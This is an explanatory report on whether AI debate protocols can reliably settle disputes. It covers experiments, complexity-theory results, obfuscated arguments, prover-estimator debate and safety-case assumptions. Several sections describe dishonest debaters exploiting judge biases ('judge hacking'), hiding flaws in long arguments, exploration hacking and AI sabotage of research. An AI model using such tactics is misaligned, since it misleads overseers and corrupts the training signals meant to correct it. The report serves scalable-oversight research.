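# Whether debate with fixed judging criteria can reliably settle disputes about facts or values

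## What a debate protocol is and what a reliable verdict would be

A debate protocol is a set of rules for settling a question by argument. Two sides defend opposite answers before a judge, who decides between them on criteria that both sides know in advance. Courts and debating societies have long worked in roughly this way. In AI research, the idea goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed it as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In this version, the debaters are AI systems and the judge is a person or a weaker AI system. Some researchers also use "debate" for a round-robin discussion among several models that ends in a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes that from debate before a judge, and this report covers only debate before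 a judge.

### One dispute, from question to verdict

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports a New York University experiment in which members of the university's debate team argued about old science-fiction stories. One of the published transcripts shows every part of a debate protocol. The question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy in a story titled "The Cool War", sold small arms to the Cubans. Answer A was that he wanted a scapegoat for his own plans. Answer B was that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. The debaters were randomly assigned sides. Both debaters had read the story, but the judge had not. The permitted evidence was short verbatim quotes, which the software highlighted so that the judge could tell them from the debaters' own claims.

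The debaters gave simultaneous opening statements, and then the judge, debater A and debater B took turns repeatedly in that order. Each turn was limited to 750 characters, of which 250 could be quotes. The judging criteria required the judge to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct and to state a probability for each answer.

The judge began at 50% for each answer. Debater A quoted a passage from late in the story, in which two Cuban agents are arrested with a cache of arms and complain that "a fat little Russian" framed them. Debater B quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, just before the sale, that "we favor any disturbance close to the United States". The judge missed the mention of arms in A's evidence, lowered A to 30%, and asked A to show that the fat little Russian was Pashkov. A quoted a line in which Pashkov gives his hospital-gown size as "short and fat",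 and complained that the judge had overlooked the arms. The judge raised A to 60% and asked how the framing had worked. A quoted a passage in which Pashkov takes an invoice from the Cubans and leaves it in a stolen car, where the authorities later find it. B responded by quoting more from the sale. The judge noted that all of A's evidence came later in the story than B's and that B had not contested it, then raised A, whose answer was correct, to 99% and closed the debate.

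Under the stopping rule, the judge decided when to end the debate, and the scoring discouraged delay. The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Before the time penalty, 99% on the correct answer scores about −0.01, 60% scores −0.74 and 50% scores −1. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the final probability the judge gave to that debater's answer. It had no time penalty, so debaters who expected to lose had no reason to lose quickly. Michael and colleagues picked this transcript by hand to show a debate that went well, so it illustrates the procedure but isn't evidence that the procedure works.

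Other protocols use different rules. In the original game of Irving and colleagues, the debaters choose their own answers, and may choose the same one. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge names a winner under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." In a proposer-critic debate, one side offers an answer and the other comments on it. In the version that Elasky and colleagues study, the critic may agree with the answer.

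### Why anyone would supervise AI this way

Developers commonly train AI systems by having people or another model score their outputs, then making the high-scoring kind more frequent. When the ratings come from people, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It works as long as the raters can recognise a good answer. If they cannot tell a true answer from a false one, Michael and colleagues point out, the training rewards answers that merely sound true. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect this difficulty to grow as systems match or exceed human abilities across many tasks. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael gives the example of a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment. A reader who does not understand the science has no good way to judge whether the report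 is right or how it should improve.

A debate gives that reader an opponent who knows as much as the report's author and who gains by exposing its mistakes. The reader, now the judge, only has to recognise a flaw once someone has pointed it out. Researchers class debate as part of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems that can do what their supervisors cannot.

A verdict can answer the question at hand, as in court, but researchers more often want it as a training signal. The winning debater receives a reward, and over many debates the model learns to argue, and eventually to answer, in whatever way wins. Irving and colleagues note that after such training the system can give its answer without a debate. A single wrong verdict would then matter little, but the model would learn any pattern of errors in the verdicts.

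### Testing a method on questions with known answers

Debate is meant for situations in which nobody could tell whether it had worked. Experimenters therefore test it on questions whose answers they know and withhold something from the judge. In the general design, called "sandwiching", a non-expert supervises an AI system whose ability lies between the non-expert's and an expert's, and the experimenter checks how close the result comes to expert performance. Experimenters use the known answer only for scoring and keep it from the judge and out of training because, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) remark in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, anyone who had such answers for a real task would use them directly and skip the judge.

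The easiest thing to withhold from the judge is information. Irving and colleagues describe this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more", and illustrate it with a debate over whether a photograph that only the debaters can see shows a cat or a dog. Each debater may reveal one pixel. Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who must argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and they continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals. The Pashkov debate has the same structure but uses a story instead of a photograph. The story is fiction, so the judge cannot rely on general knowledge.

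Hidden information is a special kind of advantage, though. A system may see exactly what its supervisor sees and reason better. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) came closer to that case by adding tasks in mathematics, logic and science where debaters and judge read the same question and the judge is often a less capable model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) likewise used a stronger model for the debaters, with weaker models and non-expert people as judges.

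### What to compare a debate with

Judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the known answer, means little without a comparison. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single adviser, the consultant, who argues unopposed for one answer. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a possibly dishonest expert faces one person who cannot check the expert's claims. They give the consultant twice a debater's length limit so that the judge reads as much argument per round as in a debate.

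They also ran the Pashkov question as a consultancy, with the consultant defending the wrong answer. The judge suspected something was missing and asked what an opponent would say. The consultant mentioned the arrest of the Cubans and called the scapegoat reading a tough sell, but left out the planted invoice. After eleven turns from the consultant, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, noting that evidence might still be hidden. This transcript was also hand-picked.

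The consultant's side is a coin toss, and the reason is arithmetic. Let *a* be the probability that the judge believes a consultant who is right, and *b* the probability that the judge believes one who is wrong. With each case half the time,

accuracy = ½·a + ½·(1 − b) = ½ + (a − b)/2.

A judge who always believes the adviser (a = b = 1) scores 50%, as does one who ignores the adviser and guesses. Only a judge who believes right advisers more often than wrong ones does better. With a = 90% and b = 40%, for example, the score is 75%. Without the coin toss, a judge can score above 50% without telling right advice from wrong. In a reply to Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, one of the researchers behind the consultancy experiments gave the example of a judge who could score 90%, without supervising anything, by always deferring to an adviser who is right 90% of the time.

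The coin toss also has drawbacks. Real advisers do not argue for a random answer, and Kenton and colleagues concede in the 2024 paper that a consultant who is wrong half the time is probably easy to beat. Roger therefore proposed open consultancy, where the adviser chooses which answer to defend. In another variant, double consultancy, the judge sees arguments that two advisers wrote independently. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses it to find out what an exchange between two experts adds to hearing each separately.

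These comparisons don't show whether the judge needed help, so researchers also have the judge answer alone. If a judge scores 60% with a consultant, 70% after a debate and 75% alone, debate beats consultancy by ten points but still makes the judge less accurate than having no help. The risk of this is small when the question is about a hidden story, because an unaided judge can do little more than guess. On a science question with no hidden text, the judge may already know a good deal. Experimenters usually measure the unaided judge in a separate run. Carro and colleagues instead ask each judge for an answer and a confidence level just before the debate, which also shows who changed their mind and in which direction. When there is a hidden text, Kenton and colleagues also test the same judge with the full text to set an upper benchmark.

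Accuracy can mislead even with all of these in place. If 80 of 100 proposed answers are correct, a judge who approves everything scores 80% without catching one error. Elasky and colleagues instead score the "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts separately and average the two scores with equal weight (macro-F1), which gives this judge about 0.44 out of 1.

### Accurate, consistent, robust

"Reliable" can refer to any of three properties of a debate procedure. A procedure is accurate if its verdicts match the truth. It is consistent if it produces the same verdict with a different judge, or when the same debate is rerun with the sides in swapped positions. It is robust if it stays accurate once the debaters have trained to win.

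Consistency is the easiest to measure because it needs no known answers, and it does catch some faults. A judge who favours whichever side appears first will reverse the verdict when the sides swap positions, so Carro and colleagues run their debates in both orders. But judges can agree and still be wrong. Suppose that for 30 out of 100 two-answer questions, the false answer is the one most people find natural. Two judges who always choose the natural answer will agree on all 100, and swapping the sides will change nothing. They are 100% consistent but only 70% accurate, because they are wrong on all 30 questions where they needed the debate.

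More judges may not help. If five jurors are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right about 84% of the time. But if a kind of question misleads each of them 60% of the time, the majority is right only about 32% of the time, compared with 40% for a single juror. Voudouris says in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk on oversight from the UK AI Security Institute, that juries help when jurors' errors are fairly uncorrelated but can amplify the error when jurors share a bias.

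Robustness needs its own test because training changes which arguments the judge hears. A judge might get 90 debates in 100 right and make all ten mistakes by trusting the side with more technical vocabulary. Untrained debaters will occasionally exploit this weakness by accident, but debaters rewarded for each win will learn to use it whenever they are on the wrong side, and the judge's accuracy will fall even though the judge has not changed. Carro and colleagues call this exploitation of a judge's biases "judge hacking". It is a current concern because, according to Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about the 2026 paper by Kenton and colleagues, persuading an AI judge is often easier than doing the task properly. The paper tracks the correlation between verdicts and known answers during training, and counts a decline as hacking. Outside an experiment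 there are no known answers, so nobody would see the decline or know when to stop training.

A judge who gives probabilities can also be assessed on calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. Of all the verdicts a calibrated judge gives at 80%, four in five are correct. Calibration differs from accuracy. On evenly balanced questions, a judge who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify the right answer. The logarithmic score in the Pashkov debate rewards judges for reporting their actual confidence. A judge who is 70% sure expects a score of about −0.88 by saying so and about −2.0 by claiming 99%. Michael and colleagues hope that with calibrated judges, a confusing debate will end near 50% rather than in a confident mistake.

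### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

All of this assumes that a dispute has a correct answer. A factual dispute does, whether or not anyone can check it, but a value dispute can persist even when both sides agree on every fact. Irving and colleagues give an example that contains both, a debate over whether someone should go on holiday to Alaska or Bali. Alice, who argues for Alaska, objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. How long a passport takes is a matter of fact. But two travellers could agree on passport times, temperatures and fares and still choose differently because one wants warmth and the other wants solitude. Verdicts on that choice could still be consistent, but accuracy and robustness are undefined until someone specifies whose preferences count. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*,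 Michael similarly argues that an AI system's truthfulness would not be enough to settle value-laden questions, because the people it serves value different things. The wording of a question does not always show whether values are involved. Michael and colleagues observe that the right reading of an ambiguous question depends on the user's situation, values and goals, so a debate that looks purely factual may depend on what the user cares about.

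## Why the truthful side is expected to win, and where that argument fails

Irving and colleagues base their argument for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater who lies will usually lose to an opponent who exposes the lie, and a system trained to win will end up telling the truth. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical matter. Researchers have since proved versions of it for idealised debaters, found a type of argument that defeats it, and changed the rules of debate in response.

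### The game and its equilibrium

In the 2018 game, the debaters choose their own answers, and one debater's win is the other's loss. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. If Alice opens with the second-best destination, Bob can name the best one and win, so Alice does better by opening with the best one. The same reasoning applies to each later statement, since the opponent can exploit any weak reply.

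A debater loses if even one of their claims is refuted, and changing answers partway through counts as conceding. A debate therefore follows a single line of argument, while a full treatment of the question would have to follow all of them. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go. The best first move depends on every way the game could continue, and nobody can list them all. But one game between two strong players is evidence about which moves were good, and even an amateur can count the final score.

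An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone. In a simplified game, each debater chooses either honesty or lying, and an honest debater beats a lying one with probability *h*. Two honest debaters each win half the time. If one switches to lying, that debater wins with probability 1 − *h*. Mutual honesty is therefore an equilibrium if *h* is at least ½, which is the condition the central claim has to meet. At *h* = 80%, switching to lying cuts the chance of winning from 50% to 20%. But debaters can choose a strategy for each question separately. Even if *h* averages 80%, they can gain by lying on a group of questions where *h* is 30%, provided they can tell which questions those are.

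Training also has to reach the equilibrium and stay there. Irving and colleagues hope that self-play, in which a system competes against copies of itself, will do this as it did for Go. They also describe a way it could fail. Both debaters could become honest and, without practice, forget how to expose lies. If one then started lying again, it would win.

### What ideal debaters could settle

The main theoretical support for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. The theory limits the judge to "polynomial time", meaning that the number of steps the judge takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge working alone can solve only the problems in the class called P. If one adviser proposes a solution, the judge can also settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard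 to find.

Adding an opponent lets the judge decide harder questions. Alice makes a statement, Bob replies, and the judge decides. Alice can then establish a claim of the form "there is a move that survives every possible reply", which may have no short written proof. Each further exchange adds a layer of "there is a move such that, for every reply". Irving and colleagues proved that when the number of turns may grow polynomially, optimal debaters allow a polynomial-time judge to decide every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding the winner under perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns.

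A long calculation shows how much can depend on a little checking. Suppose a ledger has 1,024 entries and an opening balance of zero. Alice says the closing balance is £50,000, and Bob says that is wrong. The judge has no time to add up the entries, so the debate goes as follows.

1. Alice states the balance after entry 512.
2. If Bob accepts that figure, the two now agree on the balance at entry 512 and disagree at entry 1,024, so the mistake must be in the second half. If Bob rejects it, the mistake must be in the first half.
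3. Alice states the balance at the middle of the disputed half, and Bob again accepts or rejects it.
4. The disputed stretch shrinks from 1,024 entries to 512, 256, 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1.

After ten halvings, they might agree that the balance before entry 700 was £31,200 and that the entry is £45, while Alice says the balance afterwards was £31,254. The judge does one addition and rules for Bob. If Alice had been right from the start, every figure she gave would have been right, and Bob would have ended up disputing a correct addition. A calculation with a million steps needs only 20 halvings, and one with a billion needs 30.

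The judge does not need to read the whole exchange. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (binary digits) a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict. In the paper's version of the ledger debate, Alice would write down the balance after every entry and Bob would point to one faulty line. Identifying one line in 1,024 takes ten bits, and the judge then looks only at that line and what it depends on. For a calculation of *s* elementary logical operations, the judge needs to inspect at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits.

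The paper's main theorem is that the problems debate can decide when the judge inspects a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the input, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with a fixed piece of extra help for each input length, and it contains exactly the problems that polynomial-length debates can decide when the judge gets such help. So any question an efficient debate can settle can be settled with the judge reading very little. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge must still inspect at least log₂ *n* bits, and letting the judge sample at random saves at most a few of them. The paper gives about 20 queries for an input of a million bits, which is log₂ of a million, but longer calculations can need more. By the *s* formula, a trillion operations would need at most 43 queries.

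All these results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and another example from Irving and colleagues shows how demanding that assumption can be. Alice and Bob debate how many prime numbers there are below some very large number. Alice states the count for the whole range and for its lower half, and Bob says which half she has got wrong. They repeat this on the disputed half until they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. For a 100-digit number this takes about 330 rounds, which a patient judge could manage. But the debaters would have to know the counts, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take on the order of 10⁵⁰ steps, far more than anyone could carry out.

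The halving method also works only if each step has one correct result. In a simulation that includes chance, such as a weather model with random disturbances, Alice can pick an unlikely but possible outcome at every step, so no single step will look wrong even if the final result is extremely improbable.

### An experiment with hidden digits

Irving and colleagues tested the game on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit pictures. Their judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels of each picture. It identified the right digit 59.4% of the time from six randomly chosen pixels and 48.2% of the time from four. In the debates, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The honest player won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four. The lying player tried each of the nine wrong digits, and the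 researchers counted a picture as a loss for the honest player if any of the nine lies succeeded.

The liar had to name the false digit before the first pixel was revealed. When Irving and colleagues dropped that rule, the liar could adapt its claim to the pixels already revealed, and the honest player's success rate fell to 74.4% and 59.7%. Under the stricter rule, the lies that worked were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Players could reveal only lit pixels, so an honest player could not show a dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

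These results support the central claim only in a narrow setting. Neither player could misreport a pixel, and a search program with full access to the judge chose the moves, so nobody had to train a debater. The baseline was random pixels, and pixels chosen by a well-informed player might help a judge even without an opponent, so the figures don't show what the opponent contributed.

A later version of the experiment added that comparison. The experimenters divided each picture into 36 cells, let the judge see four, and computed the players' best moves exactly by searching every possible play. They first used judges trained only on random cells. As a single adviser searched harder for persuasive cells, these judges' accuracy fell by 3.1% to 22.8% across six sets of pictures, but with debaters it held steady. Even so, debate at its best beat an adviser with no skill at choosing cells by no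 more than 2.9%. The experimenters then trained judges on the cells that advisers or debaters actually chose (now with sampled rather than exact play), and debate lost its advantage. In one set of runs on handwritten digits, judges reached 95.8% accuracy with an adviser and 92.3% with the best form of debate. On this evidence, an opponent protects a naive judge from exploitation. The PSPACE result also implies that debate can settle harder questions than a single adviser can, but these experiments show no sign of that yet.

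### True statements that support a false answer

A debate can go wrong even if nobody lies and the judge reasons well. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies this in a model called feature debate. The world consists of simple facts, or features, and each argument truthfully reveals one. The judge updates correctly on each fact, except for ignoring the debaters' reasons for choosing it. The debate ends after *N* arguments from each side, and a debater does better the closer its answer is to the judge's final belief.

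If the question depends on at most *N* features, the truthful side wins, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. With *N* + 1 features, the error can be as large as the scale allows.

Suppose a machine works only if all ten of its parts work. All ten do, but the judge starts out giving each part an even chance of working. Each debater has five turns. The honest debater shows that five parts work, while the other talks about the colour of the casing. The judge now puts the chance that the remaining five parts all work at (½)⁵, or about 3%. Every statement was true and the judge's arithmetic was right, but the most persuasive answer is 3% when it should be 100%. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair, because one side needs a much longer argument than the other.

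Their model also covers questions where each fact is a separate piece of evidence. Each debater shows its strongest pieces first, and the verdict is off by however much the unshown evidence favours one side. Suppose three pieces favour a claim, each multiplying the odds by 4, and twelve count against it, each halving the odds. Starting from even odds, a debate with three arguments per side ends at 64 to 8, or 8 to 1 in favour, a probability of 89%. Someone who saw all fifteen pieces would put the odds at 64 to 4,096, a probability of under 2%.

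On other questions, a debater can benefit from delaying. They can raise an objection that takes one turn to state and several to answer, and repeat this until the judge runs out of patience. Or, if each new fact may reverse the conclusion, as when the question is whether an even or an odd number of parts work, the last speaker tends to win. Kovařík and Carey suggest a check for this advantage of speaking last: if reversing the speaking order changes the debaters' payoffs a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth. The check misses some other failures, such as the example with fifteen pieces of evidence, where both speaking orders give 89%.

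Debaters in this model can only reveal facts one at a time. Real debaters can make a general claim and challenge the opponent to refute it, which Kovařík and Carey think is critical to debate's success. This would solve the problem in the machine example. The honest debater could claim that all ten parts work, and the opponent would have to name a broken one. The judge would need to check only that part, and would find that it works. But an honest opponent facing a false general claim would now have to know where it fails.

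### Flaws that neither debater can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report on debates in which people argued about physics problems in front of judges who knew little physics. The rules were stricter than in 2018. Debaters broke their answers into explicit claims, and each round then examined one disputed claim. Barnes and Christiano had found fixes for several kinds of evasion. For example, they used cross-examination to stop debaters from changing what they meant. But they found no fix for the obfuscated argument, a long, flawed argument for a false answer in which neither side can locate the flaw.

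Such an argument is easy to build. Suppose a debater has to defend a false conclusion F. The debater picks a related statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true, then claims both "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". Exactly one of these claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if it isn't. Nobody knows which, because nobody knows whether A is true. The debater then splits both claims in the same way, which gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and 1,023 of them are true.

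This resembles the ledger debate, which had one bad line among 1,024. Bob could add up the ledger, so he always knew which half to dispute, but here the honest debater has to guess. A random path down the argument reaches the false claim in one of every 1,024 debates, on average.

The honest debater often has a separate way of knowing that the conclusion is false. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a 617-digit number called RSA-2048. A quick test proves that the number has factors, without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factors below some value X and none above X. One of those claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing where the factors are, and such numbers are useful in cryptography because their factors are so hard to find.

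So the honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. This fails to persuade because a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument. In both cases, one debater says a complicated argument is sound, and the other says it probably contains an error but cannot point to it. Any step the judge checks is always right in the honest argument and almost always right in the dishonest one. The judge can't rely on length either, because honest arguments can also be long. Barnes and Christiano set out two honest arguments about the physics problems, and each had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the final claims.

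The honest debater could try to convince the judge that a real flaw in the honest argument would be easy to find. That works for RSA-2048, where a judge can learn that testing a number is much easier than factoring it. Barnes and Christiano don't expect that example to cause trouble in practice. The approach works less well in physics, where an expert may trust a method because it has worked on many earlier problems. That experience is hard to turn into steps a layperson can check.

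Barnes and Christiano could construct arguments of this kind for all the physics questions they were studying. They give examples but don't report how often the tactic won, and they found it less clearly useful in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater has simpler ways to cause confusion. The loss is clearer in theory. They conclude that if the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions backed by a written argument short enough for the debaters to check in full. In complexity terms, this narrows the class of problems debate can settle from PSPACE to MA, which is NP with a judge who may use randomness.

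### Writing out every step

One reply is to accept that limit and reduce the work of checking. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires one debater, Alice, to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. The other debater, Bob, either accepts it or points to one faulty step, and the judge examines only that step. Alice can no longer hide a flaw inside a broad claim, because Bob can see every step. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because the judge does little work and the honest debater does not do much more than solving the problem requires. The honest side can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

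Some steps call for human judgment, and people disagree, so the protocol has to handle probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study as flawed and predicts that three quarters of human raters would agree with her. Bob objects, so raters judge whether the study should be left out. Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to three quarters.

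The number of human judgments needed provably doesn't grow with the length of the argument, on one condition. If nobody's estimate of any single human judgment is off by more than some small amount δ, the probability of the final answer must not shift by more than *K* × δ, for a fixed number *K*. Without this condition, Alice could change the result by shifting a thousand estimates by a tenth of a percentage point each, too little for Bob to challenge any of them. The number of judgments grows with the square of *K*, and it can be large. At *K* = 1, the constants in the published protocol call for about 20 million samples of the single disputed judgment. A version checked with the proof software Lean uses different constants. A practical version would have to work with far fewer samples.

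Two competing provers may not be necessary. According to the 2023 paper, classic results about checking a single untrusted prover break down when a calculation consults human judgment as a black box, so the paper has two provers compete instead. But *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) presents doubly-efficient protocols for such calculations that use only one prover.

The 2023 approach works only if Alice produces a complete, human-checkable argument. For a large piece of software, this would mean documenting how and why every part works. The protocol does not help when a system knows something from long experience but cannot spell out its reasons.

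### Betting on the subclaims

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to keep the short debates of the original game while giving the honest critic an easier job. Alice, now called the prover, breaks her answer into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to state how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. Human judgment decides the last round. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she named the right direction, and loses if she named the wrong one.

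An example shows why obfuscation stops helping. Alice offers four subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 75% chance of being true. Suppose human judgment settles the next round. Alice picks one subclaim and says Bob's figure is too low. She has a 75% chance of gaining 0.25 and a 25% chance of losing 0.75, so on average she gains nothing. If instead all four subclaims are true and Alice knows it, the same bet gains her 0.25 every time. A prover can expect to gain only by knowing something that Bob's probabilities don't already reflect.

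Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the full protocol, an honest prover who can answer all of her own subclaims is guaranteed a minimum average payoff against any estimator, provided that her argument is stable. They also prove that for any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that needs only moderately more computing power and limits the prover's average payoff to roughly what her share of correct answers earns. Developers could therefore tell from the prover's average payoff whether training had worked. However, the computing power the estimator needs rises exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so that number has to stay small. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists, not how to find one without the true answers. Developers don't have those answers, so they cannot run the procedure that constructs the estimator, and ordinary training would have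 to find it some other way.

Stability limits how much small doubts about the subclaims can add to doubt about the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. The claim fails only if at least a quarter of those favourable studies are wrong. In the worst case, a random quarter of them are wrong, so each has a 25% chance of being wrong but the conclusion always fails. ρ is therefore 4, however many studies there are. An argument that needs 100 subclaims to all be true has a ρ of 100, because a 1% doubt about each could mean that one of them is always wrong.

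The first version of the theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error after joining the project, and the revised paper appeared in July 2026.

An unstable argument doesn't help a dishonest prover, because the estimator can still win. But an honest prover with a correct argument loses if it is unstable and they have no stable one to offer. Training also takes longer, because with *d* rounds it needs on the order of ρ^*d* debates before it gets a useful signal. For the ledger, which splits in two at each of ten rounds, ρ is 2 and training needs on the order of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 debates, about as many as there are entries to check. The protocol saves work only when ρ is well below the number of subclaims per round. It therefore suits conclusions that rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence better than it suits proofs, and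 Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to proof-checking software.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, made the first attempt to train language models this way. They used reading-comprehension questions about long passages, with small open models as both estimator and prover. The models had 1 billion parameters in the main runs and 3 and 8 billion in others. Stronger commercial models stood in for the human judge at the end. The estimator learned from the commercial models' labels for each subclaim, and the prover learned from its own payoffs. Neither improved reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, while the prover's average payoff stayed mostly below zero and its behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support.

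Guan and Hou conclude that ordinary training can't teach models to follow the incentives in the theory, and that the cause is structural rather than a matter of scale. Their experiment is too limited to support that conclusion. They acknowledge that they had little computing power, kept the debates shallow, and never tested obfuscated arguments. A model that can't break a claim into relevant parts is also not yet playing the game that the theorem describes. They do establish that proving honesty is the best strategy doesn't guarantee that a given model will learn it.

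### What a safety case would have to assume

Buhl and colleagues ask what a developer would need to show to rely on debate. Their example is an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it with false results. The developer would have to argue that training has brought the system close to an equilibrium of the debate game, that the system rarely gives wrong answers near that equilibrium, that its error rate stays low in use because debate and training continue, and that a small number of errors cannot cause a disaster in that setting. Buhl and colleagues leave out questions that involve value judgments, and they say that nobody can yet make this argument convincingly.

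Training gets close to equilibrium only if the system tries the strategies that would win. A system could avoid certain good arguments during training so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for detecting it but have no reliable method. They also assume a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments. They had prover-estimator debate in mind, so their argument also depends on its stability condition.

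Their remaining assumption is that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough. To show why every protocol needs this assumption, they imagine a process that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge assess the end of each line. There would be far too many arguments to do this in practice. A good debate protocol reaches the same verdict with much less work, so even a perfect one would repeat the judges' mistakes.

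The argument fails when judges make systematic mistakes. If they err at random in one verdict out of ten, honesty still wins nine times out of ten and remains the better strategy. But if they reliably believe a certain kind of false claim, *h* is below one half on those questions, and lying becomes the better strategy there. Irving and colleagues had already worried about one cause, belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. Their complexity result implies that, with a good enough judge, debate is limited only by the debaters' abilities, but they could not say whether people are good enough.

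To defend this assumption, a developer would have to show that the human judgments are free of large systematic errors and that a model can reproduce them faithfully. A model would usually stand in for the human judges because human time is too expensive for judging every training debate. Buhl and colleagues suggest checking the human judgments with trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where the answers are known. They concede that good results there may not carry over to questions nobody can verify, that judges may have biases no one has thought to test for, and that they don't know how small the systematic error would need to be. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure.

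## Agreed definitions and the problem of ambiguous terms

A word with two meanings can mislead even a judge who reasons well. Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem in their physics debates. In the early free-form versions, a dishonest debater could call a question too vague to answer and reply with a different question. Stricter rules made this harder, but debaters could still commit to a wording without committing to what it meant.

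### Choosing a meaning late

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are up to 10. The right answer is four (2, 3, 5 and 7), but the dishonest debater says five, claiming that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent challenges the first claim, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5, and if the opponent challenges the second, 5 and 7. Both lists are correct if "between" includes the end points. But the judge sees only the list for the challenged claim, and so never sees that 5 is on both.

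A debater can exploit any claim X that has one reading that is true but doesn't support the conclusion, and another that supports the conclusion but is false. The debater asserts both "X" and "X implies the conclusion", waits to see which statement the opponent attacks, and then picks the reading of X that makes that statement true. Outside AI research, this is known as the motte-and-bailey fallacy.

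The ambiguity in "between" is easy to spot, but technical terms are harder. One of the physics questions concerned an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub. When the air escapes, the ice sinks lower and fills the space below the waterline that the air used to take up, so the water level stays the same. A debater claimed that water would spill over because "the displacement due to the iceberg" would increase. That is true of the ice alone, but water would spill only if the total displacement of the ice and air increased.

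The honest debater had to explain this in about 250 characters to someone who knew little physics, and any definition would bring in more words that needed defining. The judge also couldn't rule against debaters just for speaking ambiguously, because honest debaters do so too.

### Questioning an earlier copy

Barnes and Christiano's remedy for ambiguity is cross-examination. The system can save a copy of a debater each time the debater makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy knows everything the debater knew at the time, but not which claim the opponent went on to attack, so it can't choose a meaning that avoids the attack. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, and the judge sees only the answers that a debater chooses to quote.

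In one worked example, the dishonest debater says there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The debate narrows to the primes up to 10, and the honest debater asks a copy of the dishonest debater to define "between 5 and 10" using >, < and =. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. Only 7 is a prime in that range, so the honest debater attacks the claim that there are two. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition of the two ranges instead, because the total would count 5 twice. If the dishonest debater later gives a different definition, the honest debater can quote both.

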